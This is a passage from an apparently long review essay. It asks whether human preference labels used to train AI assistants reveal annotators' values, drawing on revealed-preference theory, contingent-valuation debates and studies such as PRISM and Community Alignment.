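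The finding matters for preference labels because developers move between these kinds of question. "Which answer is more harmful?" is closer to the factual condition, and "Should the assistant refuse to give this answer?" is closer to a verdict. An annotator might call an answer harmful and still want the assistant to give it. A researcher who treated the first judgment as a vote for refusal would overstate how restrictive the annotator wanted the assistant to be. Balagopalan and colleagues did not test AI answers, so the size of the gap there is unknown. (They call their factual condition "descriptive", but in a different sense from Röttger and colleagues, both of whose paradigms they would count as factual.)

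People may also change their answers because they know that an AI system will learn from them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite two papers by Treiman and colleagues (2024, 2025) as finding that people often do this, and sometimes override their own judgment to teach a system the norms they want it to have. Such a choice is a poor guide to what the person would choose for themselves, but it could be a better guide to what they think an AI system ought to do, which is closer to a value. A researcher would need to know which the annotator had in mind.

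Examples in the instructions can also influence annotators. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied 14 language benchmarks for which crowdworkers had written test items, mostly questions. On average, 73% of the examples in a benchmark's instructions shared one pattern of words, and about 61% of the workers' items contained it too. For one benchmark, 36% of the examples began with a phrase like "What is the name", and so did 59% of the workers' questions. When the researchers removed the examples from the instructions for two benchmarks, workers used the pattern much less often.

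These workers wrote questions, whereas preference annotators mainly judge answers. But annotators for HH-RLHF also wrote their side of the conversations they judged. If a developer's examples led them towards a few familiar subjects, the labels could miss situations that would have shown the annotators' values more clearly.

### What principles leave open

Even prescriptive instructions leave some decisions to the annotator. Suppose a tired user asks an assistant for medical advice, and the annotator has been told to favour accuracy, referral to experts and reassurance. The most accurate answer may not be the most reassuring. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) uses a case like this to illustrate "alignment discretion", the latitude annotators have to decide which answer is better.

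Buyl and colleagues measured it in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and in PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset. Neither came with a complete list of principles, so they took 21 from an earlier project in which members of the public had helped write principles for an AI system. They had the language model GPT-4o judge which answer in each pair better followed each principle. The principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. In the rest, either all the principles that favoured an answer favoured the same one, or no principle favoured either answer.

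Human annotators went against a consensus of the principles in 28.9% of the relevant cases in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call these choices "arbitrary", which is a strong word given that the annotators had never seen the 21 principles and GPT-4o may have applied them incorrectly. An annotator could have departed from the consensus through carelessness or for a good reason that the principles didn't cover.

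When principles conflict, an annotator's choice can reveal which they consider more important. In HH-RLHF, annotators most often sided with principles against conspiracy theories, racism and sexism, and cruelty. They gave low priority to being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech. Their task, however, was to identify harmful answers, and Buyl and colleagues note that the low rank of helpfulness fits that focus. The low rank of free speech, likewise, may not mean that the annotators cared little about it.

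PKU-SafeRLHF allows a more direct comparison because it has separate labels for which answer is better overall, which is more helpful and which is safer. Buyl and colleagues used each set of labels to rank the principles by priority. The overall ranking put 25.6% of pairs of principles in the opposite order to the helpfulness ranking, and 32.1% in the opposite order to the safety ranking. A ranking of values inferred from such labels therefore depends partly on which question the annotators were answering.

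Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that longer lists of principles would not remove the need for judgment, because somebody still has to decide what a principle requires in a particular case. The annotator may make that decision, but it may also come from the instructions, a rule for breaking ties or the method of combining labels, and the final label does not show which.

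### What agreement shows

A developer could reply that these problems come from vague instructions, and that clear ones make annotators agree. Clarity can help, since a definition of "helpful" will at least get annotators to judge the same thing. Survey researchers define their terms for the same reason.

But a developer can clarify a question without supplying the answer. "Which answer would you rather receive if you wanted to improve your novel?" is clearer than "Which answer is better?", and people who value frankness can still answer it differently from people who don't. "Prefer the answer that contains more criticism" is clearer still, but both groups should then choose the same answer. The high agreement in Röttger and colleagues' prescriptive group came from instructions of this second kind. It shows that people can apply the same guidelines consistently, but it is little evidence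 of whether they would endorse them.

Instructions can influence labels even when agreement is low. In *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, Chiang and Lee (2022) had crowdworkers mark the words in a text that supported a given conclusion, such as that a film review was positive. Workers who saw examples with long phrases marked more words than those who saw examples with only the key words, but providing examples did not make workers agree with each other more. A precise definition of an important word raised agreement, but only on some of the data.

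Quality checks based on agreement can also remove the most informative labels. Suppose annotators choosing between a frank answer and a reassuring one follow company guidelines that favour criticism 90% of the time, and use their own judgment the other 10%. At the rates assumed earlier, when people use their own judgment, those who value frankness pick the frank answer 80% of the time, and others pick it 30% of the time. Overall, the first group picks it 98% of the time and the second 93%.

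A frank pick then has a likelihood ratio of 0.98/0.93, or 1.05, and raises a 50% probability that the annotator values frankness to only 51%. A reassuring pick has a ratio of 0.02/0.07, or 0.29, and lowers the probability to 22%, the same as without guidelines. In practice, some reassuring picks would be slips, which would make reassuring picks weaker evidence. But a company that discards them all as errors, or dismisses the annotators who make them, will learn almost nothing from the remaining labels about who values frankness.

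## Whether choosing an answer reveals a preference

Even when an annotator is clearly asked for their own judgment and gives it, a researcher still has to assume that picking one answer over another shows which one the annotator prefers. Economists have made a similar assumption about shoppers since the 1930s. In their theory of revealed preference, the inference works only if a person's choices meet precise conditions, and critics have identified what else an observer needs to know.

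### The weak axiom

Economists once explained purchases by the utility, or satisfaction, that people got from goods, but most doubted that anyone could measure it. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed doing without the concept of utility. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) describes the aim as "eliminating the last vestiges of utility analysis" from economics. Samuelson developed the approach in 1948 under the name "revealed preference".

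Its central rule is the weak axiom. If a shopper buys basket A when they could have afforded basket B, they must not buy B on another occasion when they could afford A. In symbols, let p and q be the prices on the two occasions, and let p·A be the cost of basket A at prices p. If the shopper buys A at prices p and B at prices q, then:

if p·B ≤ p·A, then q·A > q·B

The table shows a shopper choosing between basket A (four loaves of bread and two cheeses) and basket B (two loaves and three cheeses). It gives two versions of the second week.

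| Occasion | Price of a loaf | Price of a cheese | Cost of A | Cost of B | Shopper buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $2 | $4 | $16 | $16 | A |
| Week 2, axiom satisfied | $4 | $2 | $20 | $14 | B |
| Week 2, axiom violated | $2 | $5 | $18 | $19 | B |

In week 1 the shopper could have had B for the same money, so buying A reveals a preference for A. Buying B for $14 in week 2 is compatible with that preference, because A would have cost $20. Buying B for $19 is not, because the shopper could have had A for $18.

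Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1950 that somewhat stronger conditions on choices have the same implications for demand as the theory that assumes preferences from the start. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite record of choices. Training a reward model on preference labels is similar, but allows for random error.

Answers from an AI assistant have no prices, but the axiom also applies to choices from sets of options. If someone picks A from a set that includes B, they must not pick B from any set that includes A. Suppose an annotator picks a frank answer about a novel over a reassuring answer, and later sees both beside a third answer that explains how publishing works. The annotator would violate the axiom by picking the reassuring answer, but not by picking either of the others.

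Annotators can violate the axiom only if they see the same two answers more than once, which rarely happens, so someone who flipped a coin for every pair would usually satisfy it. Ranking many answers at once, as OpenAI's annotators did for InstructGPT, does not test consistency either, because even a careless ranking cannot put A above B, B above C and C above A.

### Consistency needs a purpose

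Unlike older theories, which derived choices from preferences, revealed preference theory starts with choices and treats the preference as a formal summary of them, as *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains. Consistency is then a property of the choices alone, whatever the person's motives.

The economist Amartya Sen rejected this idea, arguing in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that nobody can determine whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. In an example from Dietrich and List, a polite guest always takes the second-largest piece of cake. Offered a small, a medium and a large piece, the guest takes the medium one. If the large piece is gone, the guest takes the small one. These choices violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, even though the guest follows the same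 simple rule both times.

Annotators could follow rules like this. One who thinks an assistant should be critical but never give the harshest answer available might pick moderate criticism over mild when a harsh answer is also an option, and mild over moderate when it isn't. A developer who checked only for consistency would count this annotator as careless. If the developer knew the reason for the choices, they would learn something about what the annotator values.

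Sen (1973), *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, used the fable of Buridan's donkey, which starved because it could not decide between two haystacks. Under revealed preference theory, if the donkey had eaten from one haystack to save its life, that choice would have meant that it considered that haystack at least as good as the other. But the donkey might have been unable to compare them. Annotators who must choose an answer before they can move on are in a similar position. Anthropic discarded the comparisons that annotators marked with the weakest preference, which would have removed some of these labels, but only where annotators used that rating to show that they could not decide.

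Sen also pointed out that people sometimes follow a moral rule against their own preference, and he saw no reason to ignore what people say about themselves. On that view, an annotator's click and written explanation are both evidence about their preference.

### Choices depend on beliefs

Another common objection is that people's choices depend on what they believe about the options. Beck, who traces the argument to the philosophers Alexander Rosenberg and Daniel Hausman, illustrates it with an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma. Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi paste after mistaking it for avocado cream. Anyone who inferred that Sam likes eating spoonfuls of wasabi would probably be wrong about what Sam will do next time.

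Hausman defines a preference as a "total subjective comparative evaluation", a ranking that takes into account everything the person considers relevant. Such a ranking leads to a choice only when combined with beliefs about what the options are and what will result from them. An observer can therefore infer the preference from the choice only if they also know the beliefs. Economists can leave beliefs out when people know all the relevant facts, but *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* describes this as unusual.

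Beck describes a further objection, that a preference cannot explain a choice if it is only a pattern of choices. "She ordered the falafel because she prefers it" would then mean only that she ordered it because she orders it. The claim that annotators picked an answer because they preferred it would be circular in the same way.

Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, concedes that economists need to know something about people's beliefs, but only to describe the options correctly. As Beck sets out the proposal, the description should match what the person believes about each option and include any feature that would change their choice if they believed it was present or absent. On this account, Sam chose a spoonful of avocado cream, so the choice reveals nothing about wasabi. Economists can then keep treating preferences as patterns in behaviour without taking a position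 on motives.

Beck replies that the features that would change someone's choice are the same ones their preferences respond to. An economist therefore can't describe the options properly without the information about motives that the theory was meant to avoid.

In *Reply to Hausman* (2023), Thoma suggests that economists first ascribe whatever preferences capture a person's choices, and then ask which mental states best explain those choices. Thoma expects that the best explanation will usually be the person's evaluation of a particular aspect of the options, and rarely a ranking of the options as wholes.

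If Thoma is right, a company that only wants to predict clicks can call the pattern in its labels a preference, but a company that makes claims about people's values also has to complete the second stage. Even the first stage requires some knowledge of what annotators thought they were choosing, because an annotator who picks an answer containing an invented statistic may believe it is the well-sourced one.

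### Two annotators with the same values

Suppose a user asks whether to rinse raw chicken before cooking it. One answer recommends rinsing, and the other advises against it because rinsing splashes bacteria around the kitchen and cooking kills them anyway. Two annotators, Ana and Ben, have the same values. Each counts a case of food poisoning as a loss of 100 and the trouble of rinsing as a loss of 1. Ana knows the facts, but Ben falsely believes that rinsing makes chicken safer.

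| Annotator | Believed risk of illness with rinsing | Believed risk without rinsing | Expected loss with rinsing | Expected loss without rinsing | Pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2% | 1% | 2 + 1 = 3 | 1 | Don't rinse |
| Ben | 1% | 4% | 1 + 1 = 2 | 4 | Rinse |

Ana and Ben have the same values but give opposite labels. If 70% of annotators shared Ben's belief and the rest shared Ana's, a Bradley–Terry reward model would score the rinsing answer 0.85 higher than the other. The assistant would learn to give advice that all of these annotators would reject if they knew the facts.

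Picking the safe answer can even be evidence that an annotator doesn't put safety before convenience. Suppose the safe answer is also the convenient one, because it spares the user from rinsing. Annotators who care only about convenience always pick it. Those who put safety first pick it only if they know the facts, and 30% of them do. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.30/1.00, or 0.30, so picking the safe answer lowers the probability that an annotator puts safety first from 50% to 23%.

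A developer could reduce the problem by showing annotators reliable information beside the answers, or by asking them to explain their choices. Ben would probably mention germs, which would reveal both the value and the mistake.

### Beliefs about the AI

Annotators may also have beliefs about the system they are helping to train. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a car that drives perfectly. Someone who expects the car to make mistakes should prefer the inland road, even if both drives they are comparing ended safely.

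To test whether people reason like this, Dandekar and colleagues recruited participants on Prolific and told them that their preferences would help improve a self-driving car. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group first watched a simulated car obey traffic laws and overtake a slower vehicle. Another watched a car drift across lanes and crash into obstacles. The control group saw no such video.

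Everyone then compared 15 pairs of driving videos. All the driving was legal, but in each pair one car drove cautiously and the other drove faster, in a way that could end badly if done imperfectly. People who had seen the crash favoured the cautious driving more than people who had seen the competent car (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. This means that if we drew one person at random from each group, the person who had seen the crash would be 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious of the two than the less cautious. The control group did not differ significantly from either of the other groups.

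The experiment is suggestive, but the researchers discarded a lot of data. They excluded all but 138 of the 259 participants, mostly for failing strict attention checks, and used only answers given with extremely high confidence. Exclusions on this scale can make randomly assigned groups less comparable. The crash video may also have made people more cautious about driving in general. However, participants who had seen the crash described the car's abilities less favourably in their written comments, which supports the intended explanation.

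Dandekar and colleagues also simulated annotators who compared routes through a small grid with a goal and two cliffs. The annotators assumed that the agent moved at random 0%, 10%, 30% or 50% of the time, and the researchers set the true rate to each of the same values. At three of the four true rates, training worked best when the annotators assumed the correct rate. When the true rate was 10%, training worked better if they assumed that the agent never moved at random.

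The same ambiguity could affect labels for AI assistants. An annotator who picks "ask your doctor" over a specific diagnosis may value caution, or may doubt that the assistant can diagnose anything. An annotator with that doubt might choose differently once the assistant improved, even if their values stayed the same. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling annotators about a system's known limitations. This could make the labels more useful for training, but a researcher who later reused them would need to know what the annotators had been told.

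### What annotators have at stake

Samuelson's shopper pays for the food in the basket and has to eat it, whereas annotators don't have to rely on the answers they choose and lose nothing by choosing a bad answer unless a quality check catches it. In this respect, their task is closer to a hypothetical survey question than to a purchase. They also often cannot check the facts in the answers.

Even choices with real stakes may not show what people value. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) distinguish revealed preferences, which fit what people do, from normative preferences, which represent their actual interests. They name five conditions under which the two are likely to differ: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, third-party marketing, and choices whose benefits and drawbacks come at different times.

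Defaults have large effects on retirement saving. At four companies where new employees had to sign up for a savings plan, 25–43% had joined six months after being hired. When the companies instead enrolled people automatically and let them opt out, the figure was 86–96%. The employees' wishes are unlikely to have differed that much. Preference labels have an advantage here because an annotator has to actively pick an answer.

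Complexity and inexperience are more serious problems for labels. Beshears and colleagues cite a study in which every ten additional funds in a savings plan were associated with a drop in participation of 1.5 to 2 percentage points. Two long answers about tax law may be as hard to compare as a list of funds. People also learn what is good for them partly from feedback, such as when someone learns to return videos on time after paying a late fee, but annotators rarely find out whether the advice they picked worked.

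Marketing can lead people to pay more for what is essentially the same product. Fees for funds that track the S&P 500 share index vary about tenfold, partly because some companies market their funds well. An authoritative tone can likewise make an AI answer more appealing, whatever its content.

Timing could make annotators' picks either better or worse evidence than users' own picks. Beshears and colleagues consider someone who gives everything in the future half as much weight as the present. An investment costs 4 units now and returns 6 units later. Today it looks like a bad deal to this person, because −4 + ½ × 6 = −1. If both the cost and the benefit were in the future, it would look like a good deal, because −½ × 4 + ½ × 6 = 1. The person would therefore plan to invest later, then fail to do it when the time came.

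Frank criticism of a novel can hurt the novelist now and improve the book later. The novelist might click on the reassuring answer, while an annotator, who feels none of the hurt, picks the frank one. The annotator's choice may be closer to what the novelist would have chosen in advance. But the annotator may have made it only because other people's hurt feelings are easy to discount.

Economists can separate preferences from mistakes by estimating a model that contains both. Beshears and colleagues note that economists then need explicit normative assumptions about which of the estimated motives deserve respect. The Bradley–Terry model does not separate preferences from mistakes, so a mistake that most annotators share looks the same as a preference.

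### The answers on offer

Annotators can rank only the answers they are shown. If a grieving user writes to an assistant, some annotators may want it to affirm the user's faith and others may want a secular answer, but they cannot express this difference if every answer shown is secular. Those who wanted a religious answer will pick the best secular one, and their labels will look the same as labels from annotators who wanted a secular answer.

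Before collecting the Community Alignment dataset, Zhang and colleagues investigated how often this happens. They used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey. One runs from traditional and religious beliefs to "secular-rational" values, which emphasise reason and social change. The other is from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasise individual autonomy.

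The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as asking for travel recommendations or help with writing. For each request, they chose among four answers in their own language. The researchers had selected three of the answers to represent the two ends of a value dimension and a balanced position between them. The fourth was the ordinary output of one of Meta's Llama models.

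Zhang and colleagues scored each pick as 1 if the answer reflected secular-rational or self-expression values, 0.5 if it was balanced, and 0 if it reflected traditional or survival values. They then averaged each person's scores on each dimension. Their main analysis left out picks of the ordinary Llama answer. In every country, most people scored near the middle, but substantial numbers fell clearly into each of the four combinations of values.

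The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 AI models. In English, nearly all the models' average scores fell on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of people scored at least as high as the lowest model score on both dimensions. The bias was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

The 41% figure depends on the assumption that people's picks express their values. Someone may choose the "traditional" travel plan because they like the itinerary. Chance also adds to the spread of scores. The two dimensions accounted for 70% of the requests, so each person saw about seven requests per dimension if the two were equally common. About a quarter of people clicking at random on the three selected answers would then score at least 0.2 away from the midpoint on a given dimension. Some of the people who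 seemed to disagree with the models may therefore have had no clear preference.

The evidence about the models alone is more robust. Developers usually produce the answers for a comparison by sampling each one independently. When Zhang and colleagues drew four answers to a request this way, 60–80% of the sets contained no traditional or survival answer. Averaged across models, an annotator would see a traditional answer in 15% of sets and a survival answer in 30%. Making the models' choice of words more random did not reliably make these answers more common.

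To address this, they had one model write all the answers in a set together and asked it for diverse values, a method they later used for Community Alignment. They call it negatively correlated sampling, because once a set includes one kind of answer, another of that kind is less likely to appear. It raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60% and the share with a survival answer to 53%, although they hadn't asked for either kind.

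Zhang and colleagues also tested whether models could learn different values from the resulting comparisons. They paired requests from the PRISM dataset with PRISM's original answers from 21 models, with independently sampled answers from one model, or with answers that one model had written together. For each value, an AI judge picked the answer that better expressed it. They trained Llama models on these picks and had the same judge compare the trained models' answers with the originals. With independently sampled answers, the fine-tuned models beat the originals on the chosen value about as often as chance. With answers written together, they won about 70–90% of the time.

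The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, agreed with the researchers' labels on 80–91% of the answers from the survey, depending on language and dimension. On 120 comparisons from PRISM, it was right 85.8% of the time about secular-rational and traditional values, and 78.3% of the time about self-expression and survival values. Using one judge for both labelling and testing is reasonable for comparing ways of producing answers, since the same judge assessed every method. But a model could also have won by learning to match what GPT-4o labels "traditional", so the win rates do not show that religious or security-minded people would prefer its answers.

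The two dimensions do not cover everything people value. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, and chose them because a dataset that misses such broad differences will probably miss subtler ones. Success on these dimensions is less informative than failure. A prompt asking for "diverse values" does not specify which differences the model's answers should include. The model might produce one religious answer about the novel and three secular ones, all four reassuring, and people's choices among them would not show who wanted frank advice.

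## What research on stated preferences teaches

Economists infer revealed preferences from what people do, and stated preferences from what people say or choose in hypothetical questions. A preference label is hard to classify because the annotator makes a real choice between real answers, but the choice has little effect on them. If labels are closer to survey answers than to purchases, economists' long dispute over what survey answers measure applies to labels too.

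### A choice with the stakes of a survey answer

An annotator who picks one of two AI-written itineraries never takes the trip, so the label has the stakes of a survey answer rather than those of a purchase, which the shopper has to live with.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, classify such data differently. They call the ratings of AI answers in the PRISM dataset "revealed" preferences, in contrast to the priorities that the same people stated in an earlier survey. This label has some justification, because PRISM participants wrote their own opening messages and reacted to actual answers, whereas the survey gave them only general descriptions. Participants also experience some qualities of an answer, such as condescension, in full just by reading it.

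Other qualities of an answer matter only later, or to someone else. For example, a person who rates an answer about safe doses of a medicine does not usually take the medicine. The same label can therefore be close to a revealed preference about tone but a stated preference about accuracy or safety. For most of what people would call values, such as honesty and fairness, labels are at least partly stated preferences.

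Annotators also help shape an assistant that many other people will use. In this respect they resemble citizens giving their views on a public good, such as clean air, which nobody buys individually. Economists have argued for decades about contingent valuation, a survey method for public goods.

### What people would pay to save birds

In a contingent valuation survey, researchers describe a programme, such as one to prevent oil spills, and ask people what they would pay for it. Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, explains that researchers ask because people may be willing to pay to protect a wilderness that neither they nor perhaps anyone else will visit, and their purchases generally do not reveal this.

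The method became contentious after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil in 1989. A US appeals court ruled that year that compensation for environmental damage could cover losses to people who never use the damaged place, if those losses could be measured reliably. Surveys could therefore affect how much an oil company owed. *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003) reports a survey that estimated what US households would pay to prevent another such spill. Exxon hired other economists to examine the method.

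That group produced the best-known experiment in the dispute. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) recruited shoppers at two malls near Atlanta. They described a plan to cover ponds of waste oil in which migratory birds were dying. Some shoppers read that the covers would save 2,000 birds a year, others 20,000 and others 200,000. On average, the three groups said they would pay $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in every group.

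The amount per bird fell from 4 cents to less than a twentieth of a cent. Individual answers varied so much that a true difference of up to about $37 between the smallest and largest programmes would fit the data, but even that would be a weak response to a hundredfold increase in birds. A person might reasonably care less about each additional bird, but it is hard to see why they would pay a substantial sum for the first 2,000 and almost nothing for the next 198,000.

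One possible explanation is that both programmes sounded small, because the researchers also told people that 2,000 birds were "much less than 1%" of the population and that 200,000 were "about 2%". Exxon's involvement is another reason for caution, although one of the researchers later wrote that the company had not influenced the work.

In a second experiment, about a programme to limit the damage from oil spills, Desvousges and colleagues varied the form of the question. When people had to name the amount they would pay, 3% said $1,000 or more, but when others were asked whether they would pay $1,000, 34% said yes.

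The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had reported a similar result in 1986, when he found that people would pay only slightly more to clean up all the lakes in Ontario than to clean up those in one region. Economists call this pattern "embedding", because the value of a good seems to depend on whether people consider it alone or as part of something larger. One region's lakes seem worth nearly as much as all of Ontario's when people value them alone, but only a fraction of that when people value them as part of the larger clean-up. Kahneman and Jack Knetsch argued in 1992 that people who answer such questions are buying moral satisfaction. If so, the number of lakes or birds would hardly matter, because people would be paying for the feeling of having helped.

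### The panel's conditions

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US agency responsible for rules on oil-spill damages, asked a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow whether the method could be trusted. In *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993) took the bird result seriously, but they were not persuaded by critics who thought the surveys contained no useful information.

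The panel set out detailed conditions. Researchers should draw a random sample and preferably interview people face to face. They should describe the programme accurately, remind people of alternatives and ask them to vote for or against it at a stated price. People should be able to decline to vote, and interviewers should ask everyone to explain their answer. Arrow and colleagues would judge a survey unreliable if it had any of these faults:

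- Many people did not respond.
- Answers did not change enough with the size of the damage.
- People did not understand the task.
- People did not believe the scenario, in particular that the environment would fully recover.
- People did not explain their votes by referring to the programme's cost or value.

The panel put the burden of proof on whoever designed the survey. It concluded that a court could use a survey that largely met its conditions as "the starting point" for assessing damages and weigh it with other evidence.

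### When the money is real

Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say they would do and what they do when the offer is real. Arrow and colleagues describe a study in which researchers asked some people whether they would donate money to maintain the flow of two Montana rivers where rare fish spawned, and gave others the chance to donate. More people were willing to donate when the question was hypothetical. But those who said they would donate named amounts similar to what actual donors gave, so the bias was mainly in whether people gave at all.

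The size of the bias varies. Desvousges and colleagues' second edition cites three experiments with deer-hunting permits, with errors of 25%, 33% and zero. Another team compared hypothetical and actual purchases of strawberries and found no significant difference. Critics who reanalysed the data found that people had tended to overstate how many they would buy, sometimes by as much as 50%. Hunters and shoppers already know what these goods are worth to them, so errors could be larger for goods that people have never had to pay for.

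The economists Richard Carson and Theodore Groves argued that survey respondents' incentives depend on whether they believe their answers have consequences. People who think a survey will affect a decision they care about have a reason to answer carefully. If they think it will affect nothing, economic theory gives no reason to expect a truthful answer, because every answer serves them equally well.

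People who believe their answers have consequences may still exaggerate if the question rewards it. Someone who wants cleaner rivers and has to name an amount can name a huge one at no cost. A yes-or-no vote at a fixed price removes this incentive. Arrow and colleagues explain that people have no strategic reason to vote yes if they would not pay the price, or no if they would. They may still vote yes to please the interviewer, or no because they think the oil company should pay.

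### A dispute that did not end

The panel's report did not settle the matter. *Contingent Valuation* (Diamond and Hausman, 1994) argued that without market prices for comparison, surveys needed to pass tests of internal consistency. One is the adding-up test. If people would pay $30 to protect one lake and then another $20 to protect a second, a separate group should be willing to pay about $50 for both. Diamond and Hausman knew of no survey that had passed such tests. Proponents blamed the failures on badly made surveys, and *Valuing the Environment through Contingent Valuation* (Hanemann, 1994) defended the method.

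The economist Jerry Hausman once thought contingent valuation "dubious", but by 2012 he thought it "hopeless". In *Contingent Valuation*, Hausman (2012) concluded that respondents often have no stable preferences to report and are "essentially inventing their answers on the fly". He wrote that the method's results should have "zero weight in public decision-making" until researchers solved its long-standing problems.

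Haab and colleagues (2013), in *From Hopeless to Curious?*, replied that dismissing the method was unwarranted while so much research remained to be done. Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2016), in *From Curious to Pragmatically Curious*, agreed that the debate was still open but stressed the limitations of current approaches. Whitehead (2024) was still arguing with the same three critics about how to conduct and interpret an adding-up test.

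### Which lessons apply to labels

Some of this dispute concerns only dollar amounts. A company that collects labels does not need to know whether a frank answer is worth $5 or $50 to anyone, so overstated amounts do not matter. Arrow and colleagues noted that market researchers estimate relative demand better than absolute demand. They even proposed asking people whether they would pay more or less to prevent a new spill than to prevent a standard one, a question with the same form as a preference label.

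Comparing two answers removes a bias only if the bias affects both equally. If people with nothing at stake are a little more generous to every answer, the effect cancels out, but it doesn't if they are more inclined to pick whichever answer seems admirable. For example, an annotator may approve of blunt criticism of a stranger's novel but dislike it when the novel is their own.

Moral satisfaction could have a similar effect. An annotator who picks an answer because it contains a safety warning may be expressing approval of safety, without considering whether the warning would protect anyone. Researchers could check this as they did with the birds, by varying the amount at stake. One group of annotators could choose between a dry, accurate answer and a charming one with a trivial error, and a second group could make the same choice with a dangerous error instead. If annotators care about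 the harm errors cause, the second group should pick the accurate answer more often.

It would be important to ask a separate group about each programme size. Arrow and colleagues rejected asking each person about several sizes, because people who see them all may adjust their answers just to look consistent.

Carson and Groves's argument applies awkwardly to labels. Labels have consequences because companies train assistants on them, but one annotator contributes a tiny share of the data and may never use the product. The consequence most likely to matter to a paid annotator is passing quality checks, which reward the expected answer. Annotators can therefore have a strong reason to label carefully but little reason to report their own preferences.

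The form of the question also affects the answers people give. Choosing between two answers resembles voting, since an annotator who wants one of them to win can do no better than pick it. A rating from 0 to 100 allows exaggeration, since someone who wants an assistant to stop moralising can give every moralising answer a 0. The difference between 3% and 34% in the oil-spill experiment shows that two ways of asking can produce very different results even when both seem to measure the same thing.

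### Stated priorities and ratings in PRISM

Researchers can use PRISM to directly compare what people say they want from AI with how they judge its answers. Before their conversations, participants used sliders to show how important it was that an AI model be factual, helpful, safe, creative and so on. Chen and colleagues compared seven of these attributes with the ratings that 1,396 participants later gave to 29,347 answers from 21 models. If stated priorities guide judgments, people who put factuality first should give more credit for it than people who put creativity first.

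The sliders had a weakness familiar from contingent valuation. Participants had no budget to divide among the attributes, so they could call one important without giving up another. Five of the seven attributes had an average importance above 75 out of 100. Chen and colleagues therefore measured relative priorities, meaning how far each attribute was above or below a person's own average rating. They had to drop 33 participants who had rated all seven attributes the same.

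They also tried three ways of measuring whether an answer was factual or creative. The table shows each method's result for factuality and its average result across all seven attributes. The last column gives the extra rating points an attribute received from people who placed it one standard deviation higher among their priorities.

| Measure | How it works for factuality | Average extra credit |
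|---|---|---|
| Text proxy | Count the numbers and capitalised words in the answer | 0.00 |
| Lens composite | Combine 12 features of the text, weighted by how well they predict people's judgments of factuality | 0.33 |
| Perceived profile | Average other participants' judgments of how factual the model's answers were | 0.85 |

Most of the text proxies were poor measures, so a researcher who used only them would conclude, without good evidence, that people do not reward what they say they want. The density of numbers and names had almost no relation to whether participants found an answer factual, and the number of cautious phrases had almost none to whether they found it safe. Participants had stated priorities about qualities they perceive, so it is unsurprising that proxies such as a count of capital letters did not match those priorities.

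The perceived profiles might have done better because they reflected general quality, since models that people considered good at one thing tended to be considered good at everything. Chen and colleagues tested this by pairing each priority with the profile for a different attribute, such as the importance of safety with perceived creativity. The average effect was then −0.06, compared with 0.93 for correct pairs in the same kind of analysis. An effect of 0.29 also remained after they removed general quality from the profiles.

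Other doubts remain because a profile averages many people's judgments, which makes it less noisy than a measure of a single answer. It also describes the model, and only through answers that participants had ranked top. The difference between the profiles and the text proxies was statistically clear, but neither differed reliably from the lens composites. The safest reading is that a gap between stated priorities and ratings may partly reflect how researchers measure the attributes.

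This is convergent but modest evidence that ratings reflect something people say they care about. The effect of 0.85 points is small compared with the typical 52-point spread between the best- and worst-rated answers in a conversation. A model with no personal information correctly predicted which of two answers a participant would rate higher 65.8% of the time, and adding the participant's stated priorities did not detectably improve its accuracy.

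More specific statements were more informative about specific choices. Participants could comment on each conversation in their own words, and some asked for shorter or longer answers. On average, participants gave 5.56 more points to an answer one standard deviation longer, but the increase was smaller among people who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations. People's relative priorities among the seven attributes had no detectable relation to the size of this increase. Even so, adding the written requests improved predictions by only 0.13 percentage points, while a better model without any personal information improved them by 1.11.

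For accuracy and safety, Chen and colleagues compared a general stated preference with a more specific one. These results therefore do not show how people's words compare with their actions. Neither the sliders nor the ratings had consequences, so someone who wanted to appear to value facts could have done so in both.

### What participants wrote that they wanted

Sliders also limit people to the attributes that researchers thought of. PRISM participants could go beyond these in the survey, where they were asked to write a few sentences telling an AI model how to behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted the 1,500 replies by the values mentioned.

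Truthfulness was the most common request, appearing in 49% of replies, followed by warmth or friendliness at 23%, usefulness and politeness at 22% each, and protection from danger at 21%. Only 9% asked for creativity. The slider figures were much higher, with average importance of 89 for factuality, 81 for safety and 70 for creativity. The two scales measure different things, but these three attributes rank in the same order on both. As with market research, the order may be more reliable than the amounts.

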